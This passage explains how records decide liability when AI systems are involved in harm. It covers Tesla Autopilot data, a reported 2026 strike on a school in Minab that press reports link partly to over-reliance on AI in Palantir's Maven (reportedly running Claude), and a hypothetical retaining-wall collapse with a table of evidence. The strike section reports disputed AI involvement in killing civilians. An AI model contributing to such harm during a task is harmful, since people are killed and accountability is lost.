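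Nobody disputed that Autopilot was on, but that fact alone would have given the jury no basis for dividing the blame. The jury also needed a record of what the car had detected and what the driver was doing in the same few seconds. The families got that record only because someone had kept the wrecked car's computer and could read it.

### When the provider doesn't know

Tesla had a copy of the data, but a provider whose model runs inside another organisation's system may not. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

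AI's part in the strike is disputed. The American military was using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

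If that is right, nobody could answer the question from Anthropic's system cards. An investigator would need the military's own records of what Claude received, what it produced, and what the person who approved the target saw. Without those records, the provider, the software company and the military could each blame another, and nobody outside could tell which was right.

### Matching the records to the claim

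The homeowner with the broken leg could sue the provider for a defective product, the engineer for negligence, or both. The table shows what the homeowner would have to prove and where the evidence might be. An AI-use flag on the design does not prove any of this, but it might prompt the homeowner's lawyer to ask for the other records.

| What the homeowner must prove | Record that could prove it | Who probably has it |
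|---|---|---|
| This provider's system did the calculation | Action log with the model name and version; the firm's contract | Engineer's firm |
| The system was defective | Test results, reports of similar mistakes, and a rerun of the same version | Provider |
| The engineer owed the homeowner a duty of care | The contract and the signed design | Engineer's firm |
| The engineer was careless | Edit log, record of approvals and verification statement | Engineer's firm |
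| The wrong figure reached the finished wall | Action log, saved calculation and signed drawings, with hashes to show that nobody changed them later | Engineer's firm and builder |
| The wrong figure caused the collapse | The calculation repeated with the right figure, and an inspection of the remains | An independent expert |
| The homeowner suffered loss | Medical records and repair bills | Homeowner |

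The row on the cause of the collapse depends least on AI records. If the builder left out the drainage, and the wall would therefore have fallen even with the right friction angle, a perfect log of the AI system's mistake wouldn't win the case and could even distract from the missing drainage.

Most of the other evidence belongs to the people the homeowner might sue, and some of it may be scheduled for deletion. The homeowner's lawyer should write to the engineer's firm and the provider as soon as the wall falls, asking them to keep the relevant logs, the model version and the original files. The lawyer should also write to the builder, asking them not to clear the rubble.
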